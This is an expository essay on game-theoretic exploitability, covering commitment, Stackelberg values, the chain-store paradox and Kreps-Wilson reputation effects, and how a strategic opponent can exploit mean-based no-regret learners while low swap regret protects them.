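# Can an agent with a fixed objective be exploited, and do randomness or emotion protect it?

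## What does it mean for an agent to be exploitable?

An agent is exploitable if another agent who knows what it wants, or how it decides, can use that knowledge to gain while leaving it worse off. The idea comes from game theory, the study of situations in which the best choice for each party (a person, firm, state, animal or computer program) depends on what the others do. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, trace the field to Antoine Cournot's 1838 analysis of two competing firms, and date its start as a discipline to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

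Game theorists usually model an agent as maximising a fixed objective, meaning one that other people's behaviour does not change. This suggests that anyone who knows the objective can predict what the agent will do and take advantage of it. How much this harms the agent depends on the game and on what we compare its result with.

### Objectives, best responses and equilibrium

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If only the ranking matters, any numbers that preserve it will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of an agent who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. The scores 3, 2 and 1 describe this agent's preferences, and so do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000, because both sets have the same order. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, because the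 agent maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

$$EU(X) = \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

An agent's utility, the objective it pursues, can differ from its material payoff, which is what it actually gains in money, fitness or profit. For example, someone may give up money to punish a cheat.

An inspection game from Turocy and von Stengel illustrates most of the remaining terms. A software vendor decides whether to inspect a customer for licence violations, and the customer decides whether to comply or cheat. Each cell gives the vendor's payoff first.

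| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

A best response is the action that maximises a player's utility, given what the others do. The vendor's best response is to inspect if the customer cheats, since −6 is better than −10, and not to inspect if the customer complies. A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. The vendor can guarantee −6 by always inspecting, and the customer can guarantee 0 by complying.

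A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In this game, no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If the vendor never inspects, the customer prefers to cheat, which makes the vendor prefer to inspect. The customer then prefers to comply, and the vendor prefers to stop inspecting. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are rules that pick each action with a set probability. If the vendor inspects with probability 0.1, cheating brings the customer an expected 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as complying. If the customer cheats with probability 0.2, the vendor expects −2 from either action. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so this is the equilibrium, with expected payoffs of −2 for the vendor and 0 for the customer.

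The last basic notion is commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one would not choose when the time came. In Turocy and von Stengel's example, an internet provider can offer high or low quality to a customer who decides whether to sign up. The provider gets a higher payoff from low quality whatever the customer does. The customer knows this, so she stays away and both get a payoff of 1. If the provider can visibly commit to high quality before she decides, she buys and both get 2. The customer's knowledge of the provider's objective hurt the provider in the original game, but she gained nothing from it either, so it would be odd to call the provider exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Cortez, who burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs, which left his soldiers no option but to fight and persuaded the Aztecs to withdraw.

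### Fixed objective, fixed rule, predictable action

An agent that always wants the same thing need not always do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a fugitive who can cross a river by any of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. If nobody is in pursuit, the safe bridge is best. But suppose an armed pursuer on the far bank will shoot the fugitive if both choose the same bridge. The pursuer can follow any reasoning that leads the fugitive to one particular bridge, and will be waiting there.

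The fugitive's objective, getting across alive, is the same in both versions, but the decision rule, the procedure that turns the objective into an action, has to change. If the fugitive picks a bridge at random with equal chances, the rule is still fixed, but the pursuer can't predict which bridge it will select even if she knows every detail of the rule. Her best choice is to wait at the safe bridge, and the fugitive then survives about 57% of the time, whereas a fugitive whose bridge she can deduce never survives. So an agent's objective and decision rule can both be fixed and public without making its actions predictable.

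An agent sometimes does best when others can roughly predict what it will do. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) discusses a model of speed traps in which each police officer covers one mile of road. In an illustrative case with 100 miles of road and 10 officers, drivers gain 20 from each mile of speeding and are fined 100 if caught. If the officers spread themselves at random over the whole road, the expected fine is 10 a mile and drivers speed everywhere. If the officers always stand in the same places, drivers slow down only for those 10 miles. But if they let drivers know that they patrol at random within one particular 45-mile stretch, the expected fine there rises to about 22 a mile, and drivers obey the limit along all of it.

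### Three channels of manipulation

Manipulation means steering an agent's choice, and it does not require changing the agent's utility function. One channel is incentives. A threat or an offer changes the consequences of each action, and therefore which action best serves the agent's objective. A second is information, since an agent that maximises expected utility will act differently if someone changes what it believes. (Kamenica also lists technology, which makes an outcome easier to bring about, as a way of influencing behaviour.) The third channel, learning history, exists only for agents that adapt to experience.

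*Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) gives an example that uses both incentives and information. A manager always wants an employee to take project 1, which is worth 2.5 to the manager. The employee wants whichever of projects 0 and 1 fits better, but only the manager knows which that is. The right project is worth 1 to the employee, the wrong one is worth −2, and moving to another team is worth 0. The employee initially thinks there is a one-in-six chance that project 1 fits. If the manager does nothing, the employee picks project 0, with an expected payoff of 0.5, and the manager gets nothing.

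- With payment alone, the manager has to hand over 2 units to change the employee's mind, and keeps 0.5.
- With information alone, the manager sometimes reveals that project 0 fits and otherwise stays silent. If the silences come a quarter of the time, they raise the chance that project 1 fits to two in three, just enough for the employee to take it. The manager averages 0.625.
- With both, the manager stays silent half the time and adds a bonus of 1 for taking project 1. The average rises to 0.75.

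The employee's expected payoff can be calculated from the same payoffs. It is 0.5 under payment alone, 0.75 under information alone and 0.5 under the combination. The employee would expect 0.5 without any manipulation, so none of these leaves the employee worse off, and selective disclosure alone leaves the employee better off. But an employee who knew the truth would always pick the right project and get 1. Whether the manager has exploited the employee therefore depends on whether the comparison is with the 0.5 expected without manipulation or the 1 an informed employee would get.

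An opponent can exploit how an agent learns over repeated rounds. For example, an agent might always choose whichever of two actions has paid more so far, a rule called follow the leader. An opponent who knows this rule and controls the payoffs can make the action the agent is about to choose pay 0 and the other pay 1 every round. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that the agent then earns nothing, although always choosing the better action would have paid 1 in at least half the rounds. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), the opponent has less power because it can only choose its own moves in a fixed game. But it knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule, and it can accept a loss now to shape how the learner responds later.

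### The ultimatum game, and exploited compared with what?

The ultimatum game is the simplest setting in which knowing someone's objective seems very useful. Two players divide 12 units (the stake in Yudkowsky's original version, according to *Probabilistic Negotiation*; other versions use 10). The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share the proposer named. Otherwise, both get nothing. They play once, without haggling, and both know the rules.

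If only whole units count and the responder cares only about its own share, it accepts an offer of 1 unit because 1 is better than none. The proposer predicts this, offers 1 and keeps 11. (Real responders often reject such offers.) A second responder has the same objective but a different decision rule, which is to reject any offer below 11. If the proposer can predict this, its best response is to offer 11 and keep 1, so the second responder gets eleven times as much as the first. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *Ultimatum Game* with 10 dollars and an offer of 9. He acknowledges that a proposer can also adopt a stubborn rule, and that no formal theory settles which of them should give way.

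Whether a responder who accepts 1 unit is exploited depends on the benchmark. It gets slightly more than its security level, which is 0, and exactly its payoff in the equilibrium found by reasoning backwards from the responder's last move. But it gets 5 units less than an equal split, and 10 less than its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy to which the other then best responds. "The equilibrium payoff" is also ambiguous in this game, because there is a Nash equilibrium for every split. "Offer 7" and "accept only 7 or more" are best responses to each other, and the same is true of any other number up to 12. The software vendor's benchmarks also differ. Its security level is −6 and its equilibrium payoff is −2, but if it could visibly commit to inspecting just over 10% of the time, the customer would comply and the vendor would lose only about 0.1.

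In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the problem mostly goes away. Security level, equilibrium payoff and Stackelberg value all coincide there, provided that players can mix, and the common figure is the value of the game. This is why researchers on poker and similar games can treat exploitability as a plain number. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) and *StratFormer* (2026) both measure it as the opponent's payoff from best responding to a strategy, minus what the opponent would get in equilibrium:

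$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*$$

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. The game's value is 0. A player who shows heads 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who knows this can win 70% of rounds and lose 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 units per round.

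Exploiting an opponent is risky. A player who responds to a suspected 70% habit by playing one side every time becomes completely predictable, and will lose every round if the other player catches on. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses the same game to show that a player can gain more from trusting its beliefs only by accepting more risk if they are wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the cautious alternative, in which a player exploits an opponent's mistakes only while still guaranteeing itself the value of the game in expectation.

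Outside zero-sum games, one has to choose a benchmark for exploitability and state it. Hartline, for instance, counts a learning algorithm as manipulable only if the player steering it earns more than their own Stackelberg value.

Whether an agent counts as exploited also depends on whether we compare material payoffs or utilities. A responder who hates unfairness and rejects an offer of 1 is a unit poorer, but has still done the best it could by its own values. The forum essay *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that if a player values fairness, a game with money payoffs is not really the game that player is playing. A commenter on the essay doubts that it means anything to call one agent more successful than another when their values differ. That doubt seems right to me for utility, but two players' gains in money or fitness can still be compared whatever they value.

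### How this differs from a money pump

Philosophers have an older and more famous exploitation argument about agents with inconsistent preferences. In the opening example of Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a small pay cut, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is larger. Starting with A, the candidate pays $20 to swap to C, another $20 to swap to B, and another $20 to swap back to A. The candidate has now paid $60 to end up with the original contract, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

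A candidate who looks ahead can escape this version by taking C and refusing the next swap. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, he offers B, and if the candidate refuses again, he offers a free choice between A and C. A candidate who reasons backwards sees that they would choose C over A at the end. The dean's second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. Since the candidate prefers A to B by some margin, they will pay a small enough fee, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing both offers and then choosing A.

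No agent with a utility function can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would need a higher utility than itself. Gustafsson argues that agents who maximise expected utility and look ahead avoid exploitation even when the series of offers is infinite. The benchmark for exploiting an agent with cyclic preferences is also uncontroversial, because the victim pays for something it could have kept for free.

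Consistent preferences give no such protection in the ultimatum game. A responder that accepts 1 unit out of 12 has no cycle in its preferences, knows the whole game in advance and never pays for what it already had. It gets only 1 because the proposer moves first and can predict its response.

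## What can someone gain by knowing an agent's objective?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer facing a selfish responder finds its best offer, 1 unit out of 12, by backward induction. It works out what the player with the last move will do, then what the player before that will do given that, and so on back to the start. The method works in any game with a definite end, provided each player is sure of the objectives of those who move later.

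The proposer has to be fairly sure that the responder will accept a low offer. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *r* that the responder will reject anything below an equal split. Offering 1 unit then brings the proposer an expected 11(1 − *r*), while offering 6 brings it 6 for certain. The equal split is better once *r* exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. A responder who would have accepted 1 unit then gets 6 because the proposer doubted that it would.

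### Empty threats

A selfish responder might announce that it will reject anything below 6. But if it carried out this threat, it would lose whatever was offered, so a proposer who knows its objective will ignore the announcement and offer 1 anyway.

The same reasoning can protect the target of a threat. Suppose a racketeer demands 5 from a shopkeeper and threatens to burn down the shop, which would cost the shopkeeper 50 and the racketeer 3 in effort and risk. If they meet only once and the racketeer cares only about its own payoff, it won't burn the shop after a refusal, because it would lose 3 and gain nothing. A shopkeeper who knows this will refuse. But if the racketeer could visibly commit to burning the shop after a refusal, a shopkeeper who maximises its own payoff would pay, because losing 5 is better than losing 50.

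An agent with a known objective can't make costly threats work unless it can commit to them. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) criticizes earlier models on this point, in which an established firm keeps a rival out by threatening a price war. If the rival enters anyway, sharing the market is usually more profitable than fighting, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat. Trockel (1986) also treats credibility as the crucial point in the debate about such threats.

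### The Stackelberg value

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how much a player who can commit to a strategy can gain from knowing another's objective. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and picks Left, so both get 1. If the leader can first commit to Down, the follower's best response is Right. The leader then gets 2, and the follower still gets 1.

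The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays Down with probability *p*, the follower expects 1 − *p* from Left and *p* from Right, so Right is a best response whenever *p* is at least 1/2. The leader then expects

$$3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1/2. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 2.5, and the follower gets 0.5.

At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that it picks Right. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) justifies this assumption by noting that the leader can often get the choice it wants by changing its strategy slightly. For example, if the leader plays Down 51% of the time, Right is strictly better for the follower and the leader gets 2.49.

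The commitment has to be binding. If the leader only says that it will play Down, it can still gain 1 by switching to Up, so the follower will pick Left. The follower also has to see the probabilities but not the row the leader draws. If it saw the row, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader could never get more than 2.

The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs quite precisely to choose the best mixture. Suppose Right against Down is really worth 0.9 to the follower, not 1. Against an even mixture, the follower now expects 0.5 from Left and 0.45 from Right, so it picks Left. The leader gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would have got without committing.

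With accurate knowledge, though, being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader in a two-player game. The leader can commit to the strategy it would have played in its favourite Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium response is still a best response. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the leader's payoffs are at least as high as in the simultaneous game, but find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The leader must be able to mix because committing to a single move can hurt it. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower who sees the leader commit to rock will play paper, but committing to play each option a third of the time does not lower the leader's expected payoff.

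### A limit on the follower's loss

In Conitzer's game, the leader's commitment cuts the follower's payoff from 1 to 0.5. No commitment could cut it further, because 0.5 is the follower's security level, and an agent that best responds to a commitment never gets less than its security level.

The proof is short. Let *τ\** be the strategy that guarantees the follower its security level *s*, and suppose the leader commits to some strategy *x*. The follower could still play *τ\**, so its best response must pay at least as much as *τ\** does against *x*. And *τ\** pays at least *s* against everything:

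$$\max_{\tau} u_F(x,\tau) \;\ge\; u_F(x,\tau^*) \;\ge\; \min_{x'} u_F(x',\tau^*) = s$$

In Conitzer's game, the most the follower can guarantee itself is 0.5, by choosing Left and Right with equal probability. So the leader's best commitment reduces the follower's payoff to exactly this security level.

This limit can leave the follower with little protection. The shopkeeper's security level is −50, because the shopkeeper can't physically stop the racketeer from burning the shop. Paying 5 leaves the shopkeeper far above that level but still worse off than if the racketeer had never come. The proof also assumes that the follower knows what the leader has committed to, which an agent that has to learn from past rounds may not. The limit applies to payoffs measured by the follower's own objective, so it guarantees nothing about money or fitness if the follower cares about something else.

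### The chain-store paradox

In a one-off game, a known maximiser can't make empty threats believable. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a repeated game in which carrying out a few early threats at a loss doesn't make later ones believable either.

A chain store operates in several towns, and in each town one local competitor decides whether to enter the market. The competitors decide in turn, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain either shares the market or fights a price war. Suppose the payoffs in each town are as follows.

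| | Entrant | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, chain shares | 2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, chain fights | −1 | −1 |

In the last of the ten towns, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share, and the last competitor will enter whatever has happened before. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the last competitor, so the chain will share there too, and the competitor in that town will also enter. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and gets 2, and the chain shares every time and gets 0. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first entrant or two, because each fight costs it 1 and each later competitor it scares off is worth 5.

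Milgrom and Roberts point out that the argument applies even if the chain has fought every entrant so far. The next competitor would still expect it to share, because the chain's past behaviour doesn't change what is now in its interest. The chain earns a total of 0, which is its security level. It could have earned 50 by committing in advance to fight every entrant.

In another Nash equilibrium, the chain plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters, so the plan costs the chain nothing. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reject this equilibrium because the chain would not carry out the plan if someone entered in the last town. Selten's result concerns perfect equilibria, in which every player would be willing to carry out its strategy at every point in the game, including points that are never reached.

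Selten called the conclusion a paradox because he found it implausible. In 1981 Rosenthal proposed replacing the equilibrium analysis with an ordinary decision problem, in which each player assigns subjective probabilities to every later move. A competitor who had watched several price wars could then reasonably expect another. Kreps and Wilson object that this leaves the competitors' expectations to the analyst's judgement.

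### How a little doubt protects the chain

Kreps and Wilson keep the equilibrium analysis but assume the competitors are slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. With a small probability *p*, the chain is a "fighter", which does better in the short run by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because it has unusual costs or enjoys being tough. Otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs above.

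In the last town, an ordinary chain will share and a fighter will fight. The competitor therefore expects 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* from entering, and stays out only if *p* is above 2/3.

With two towns left, a smaller probability is enough. Suppose *p* is below 2/3, and consider what an ordinary chain would do if the first of these two competitors entered:

- If it always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from seeing a fight. That competitor would still put the probability of a fighter below 2/3 and enter, so the chain would have fought for nothing.
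- If it never fought, a fight would prove that the chain was a fighter and the last competitor would stay out. An ordinary chain would then want to fight, paying 1 now to gain 5 later.

So in equilibrium an ordinary chain fights some of the time, just often enough that a competitor who sees a fight puts the probability that the chain is a fighter at exactly 2/3. By Bayes' rule, that probability is *p* divided by the overall probability of a fight, so the overall probability of a fight is *p* ÷ 2/3 = 1.5*p*. The competitor with two towns left stays out if the overall probability of a fight is above 2/3, that is, if *p* is above 4/9. By the same argument, each extra town multiplies the threshold for *p* by 2/3.

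| Towns left | Probability of a fighter needed to deter entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 44.4% |
| 3 | 29.6% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

These figures match the original model. Kreps and Wilson scale the payoffs so that an entrant gets *b* if the chain shares and *b* − 1 if it fights. Dividing 2 and −1 by 3 gives 2/3 and −1/3, so *b* is 2/3 here. An entrant in their model stays out if *p* exceeds *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left. In their illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fighter keeps competitors out when more than ten towns remain.

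Suppose there are 100 towns and competitors think there is a 2% chance that the chain is a fighter. The first 91 stay out because they expect even an ordinary chain to fight them, since sharing once would reveal that it was ordinary and lead every later competitor to enter. The 92nd competitor enters, and an ordinary chain then fights about half the time. If it shares, all later competitors know that it is ordinary and enter. If it fights, the probability that it is a fighter rises to about 3.9%, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. An ordinary chain expects to earn 455 over the whole game, compared with 0 if everyone had been certain of its payoffs. The first 91 competitors each miss out on the 2 they would have earned under certainty.

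Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern from doubt about the chain's decision rule. In their version, an ordinary chain loses by fighting in any single town, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a rule of always fighting, and another small chance that it always shares. As these chances shrink towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the threat of them still deters entry. They suggest a possible real case: when Procter & Gamble introduced Folger's coffee in the eastern United States, it met fierce price wars with Maxwell House, which may have been central to its decision not to enter New York City. They admit, though, that in another of their examples, ocean shipping, it is hard to tell whether firms cut prices to deter later entrants.

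Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that deterrence can survive even when every competitor knows that the chain is ordinary but isn't sure that the others know it. The chain may then fight to keep up its reputation with the others, so each competitor has a reason to stay out. Selten's argument needs the payoffs to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, which almost never holds outside a model.

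This protection works only if the chain puts enough value on future income. With the payoffs above, an ordinary chain gives in to the first entrant if it values income in the next town at less than a sixth of income in the present one. The result also depends on what the doubt is about. A small chance that the chain always shares would not deter anyone by itself. Kreps and Wilson suspect that an analyst could produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and they acknowledge that game theory offers no help in choosing it.

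Both players can do badly when each is unsure of the other's objective. Kreps and Wilson also study a chain that faces the same competitor repeatedly, when each suspects that the other might be tough. Both then have a reputation to protect, and they may fight a war of attrition, each hoping the other will give up first. Once the war begins, an ordinary chain and an ordinary competitor each expect to gain nothing from the rest of the game.

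### When doubt matters less, and when being known helps

In the chain-store game, an ordinary chain gets nothing when competitors are certain of its objective, and almost everything when they are slightly unsure. A 2% doubt helps the chain so much because there are many later towns in which a reputation can benefit it. The same doubt does much less in a single encounter. In Conitzer's game, suppose there is a 2% chance that the follower always plays Left. The leader's best commitment is still an even mixture, its expected payoff falls only from 2.5 to 2.46, and an ordinary follower still gets 0.5.

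A leader can also allow for small errors in its model of the follower. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies followers that may choose something slightly worse than their best response, and finds that the leader's payoff rises smoothly to the full Stackelberg value as the follower's possible loss shrinks to zero. In Conitzer's game, if the follower might pick any column that gives it within 0.1 of its best payoff, the leader can play Down slightly more than 55% of the time and get almost 2.45.

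When two agents' interests coincide, an agent can do worse if the other is unsure of its objective. Suppose Ann books a restaurant and Ben then decides whether to join her. Both get 2 from a Thai meal together, 1 from pizza together, and 0 if Ben stays at home. If Ann knows what Ben likes, she books the Thai restaurant and both get 2. If she thinks it more likely than not that Ben hates Thai food and would stay at home, she books the pizzeria, and Ben gets only 1.

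Being predictable can help even when two agents compete. For example, two firms with no costs could choose at the same time, or one could commit first. In one market, they choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the other, they choose prices, and each firm's unit sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. The profits are as follows.

| | Each firm, choosing together | Leader | Follower |
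|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Firms choose prices | 16 | 18 | 25 |

In both markets, the leader raises its profit from 16 to 18 by anticipating the follower's response. In the first, it raises output from 4 to 6 because it knows that the follower will cut back to 3, and the follower loses almost half its profit. In the second, it raises its price from 4 to 6 because it knows that the follower will raise its own only to 5. The follower undercuts the leader, sells more and earns the higher profit.

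This is an instance of a general result by von Stengel. In a symmetric market with two firms, under standard assumptions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both had chosen at the same time. Hartline describes a similar pricing case in which a leader commits to a high price and its rivals respond with medium-high prices. All the sellers are better off than in the low-price equilibrium, while buyers pay more.

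## Can an agent that learns be steered by a player who knows how it learns?

A follower in a Stackelberg game knows what the leader has committed to, but many agents have to rely on experience. For example, a company that bids for advertising space thousands of times a day may know only how well different bids have done so far, and may let a learning algorithm choose its bids. An opponent who knows the algorithm can choose actions partly for their effect on what the algorithm learns.

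### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is the most it could have earned by playing one action in every round, minus what it actually earned. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action *a* in round *t*, and $a_t$ is the action the learner chose, its regret over *T* rounds is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

This takes the opponent's moves as given, even though the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had.

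A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Exponential weights, for example, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weight more the better that action would have done in the latest round, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. No deterministic rule can give the same guarantee. For *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline shows that the expected regret per round of exponential weights over *T* rounds is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, which is about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

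Swap regret is a stricter test. It takes all the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, asks how much more the best replacement would have earned in those rounds, and adds up the answers for every action:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(\pi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where *π* is any rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. For example, a commuter might find that no single way of travelling would have been quicker over the whole year, but that cycling would have saved her ten minutes on each day she took the bus. She has no regret, but she does have swap regret.

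*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "mean-based" for learners that favour the action that has done best on average so far. If one action's total payoff is more than *γT* behind another's, a mean-based learner picks the worse action with probability at most *γ*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *γ* shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Exponential weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based.

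### What a patient opponent can always get

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs, an opponent can get almost its Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. The opponent doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. It plays the same mixed strategy in every round, chosen so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. The learner loses something each time it responds differently, so it can't do that often without building up regret.

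In Conitzer's game, a leader that plays Down 51% of the time makes Right worth 0.02 more per round than Left to the follower. A follower that learns using exponential weights has a total expected regret of at most about 1,665 over a million rounds, so it picks Left in at most about 83,000 of them, or 8%. The leader therefore averages at least 2.32 a round. Over 100 million rounds, the leader averages at least 2.47, close to the 2.49 it would get from a follower who knew its strategy. The learner gets about 0.5 a round, as an informed follower would.

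A no-regret learner still gets at least about its security level in the long run. Whatever the opponent has played, at least one fixed action would have earned the learner that much on average, and the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed action.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

Against a mean-based learner, an opponent can sometimes earn much more than its Stackelberg value by changing what it plays over time. In a review, Hartline works through an example from Deng and colleagues. In the table, the opponent picks the row and its payoff is listed first. The 0.02 stands for Hartline's *ε*, a small positive number.

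| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which would give it 2. But if it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Up with a probability *p* between 1/2 and about 0.98, the learner plays Right and the opponent gets 2 − 4*p*, which is at most 0. If *p* is higher, the learner plays Left and the opponent gets 0. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

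Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The opponent plays Up for the first 500 rounds and Down for the last 500. The table shows each action's total, which is what the learner would have earned by playing that action from the start.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
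| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | switches to Right |
| 750 | −240 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | Right, until the end |

From round 501 onwards, Mid gives the learner 1 every round and Right gives nothing. But Mid would have lost 500 in the first half, and its total takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 490 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each. That makes 980 in total, or an average of 0.98 a round, which approaches 1 as *ε* shrinks.

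The opponent plays Up half the time, as it would if it committed to its best mixed strategy, but it times its moves to the learner's. It plays Up only while the learner is playing Left, when it loses nothing by doing so, and plays Down mostly while the learner is playing Right. A real mean-based learner shifts its probabilities gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that this makes little difference over a long game, and that the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

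The learner is exploited according to only one of the four benchmarks, swap regret. It earns 10 from the first 500 rounds, loses 10 in the next 10 and gets nothing after that, so its total is 0. This equals its security level and what it would get if the opponent committed to its best mixed strategy. The learner also has no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0. But it would have earned 490 more by playing Mid whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is 0.49 a round.

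### A buyer who loses the whole gain from trade

Braverman and colleagues studied a case in which manipulation clearly hurts the learner. In every round, a seller offers one item to a buyer whose value for it varies at random and who chooses bids with a mean-based algorithm. Suppose the item is worth $10 to the buyer in 40% of rounds and $5 in the rest. The seller's best fixed price is $5, which earns it $5 a round and leaves the buyer with an average gain of $2. Braverman and colleagues show that by changing the terms over time, the seller can collect almost the full average value, $7 in this example, and leave the buyer with almost nothing.

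At first, the seller gives the buyer the item for free when it bids high. High bids therefore build up a good average payoff, and the buyer keeps making them after the seller starts charging very high prices. The seller has to time this change carefully across the different bids, but it doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

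This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it, and Braverman and colleagues admit that it looks nothing like a normal auction. They also study more natural formats, in which overbidding never pays and the buyer never overbids. The seller can still beat the best fixed price in these formats by lowering its minimum price over time, but it generally can't take everything. Finally, they construct a different no-regret algorithm for the buyer, against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price in every round.

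The threat is plausible in online advertising. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov and others, which found that bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

### Why low swap regret protects a learner

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round approaches zero, an opponent can't earn more than about its Stackelberg value per round. They group the rounds by the learner's action and, for each action *b*, define *x* as the mixed strategy that plays each of the opponent's moves as often as the opponent made it in those rounds.

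- If *b* is a best response to *x*, the opponent could have committed to *x* in a one-off game and got the response *b*. Its average payoff in these rounds therefore can't be higher than its Stackelberg value.
- If *b* is not a best response to *x*, the learner would have earned more by playing something else in these rounds, and the difference counts towards its swap regret. Since this vanishes, such rounds can add very little to the opponent's average.

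In Hartline's example, the opponent played Down in all 490 rounds when the learner played Right. Right is not a best response to Down, so a learner with low swap regret would not have kept playing Right.

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action to find the best replacement for that action. The copy for Right, for example, weights each round by the probability with which the learner played Right in that round. When the learner switches to Right, this copy has given almost no weight to earlier rounds, so it soon favours Mid.

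A learner that adapts quickly can still be exploited. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, describe a learner that has low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, not just over the whole game. In a game with three actions for each player, an opponent can average 1/2 a round against it, which is more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

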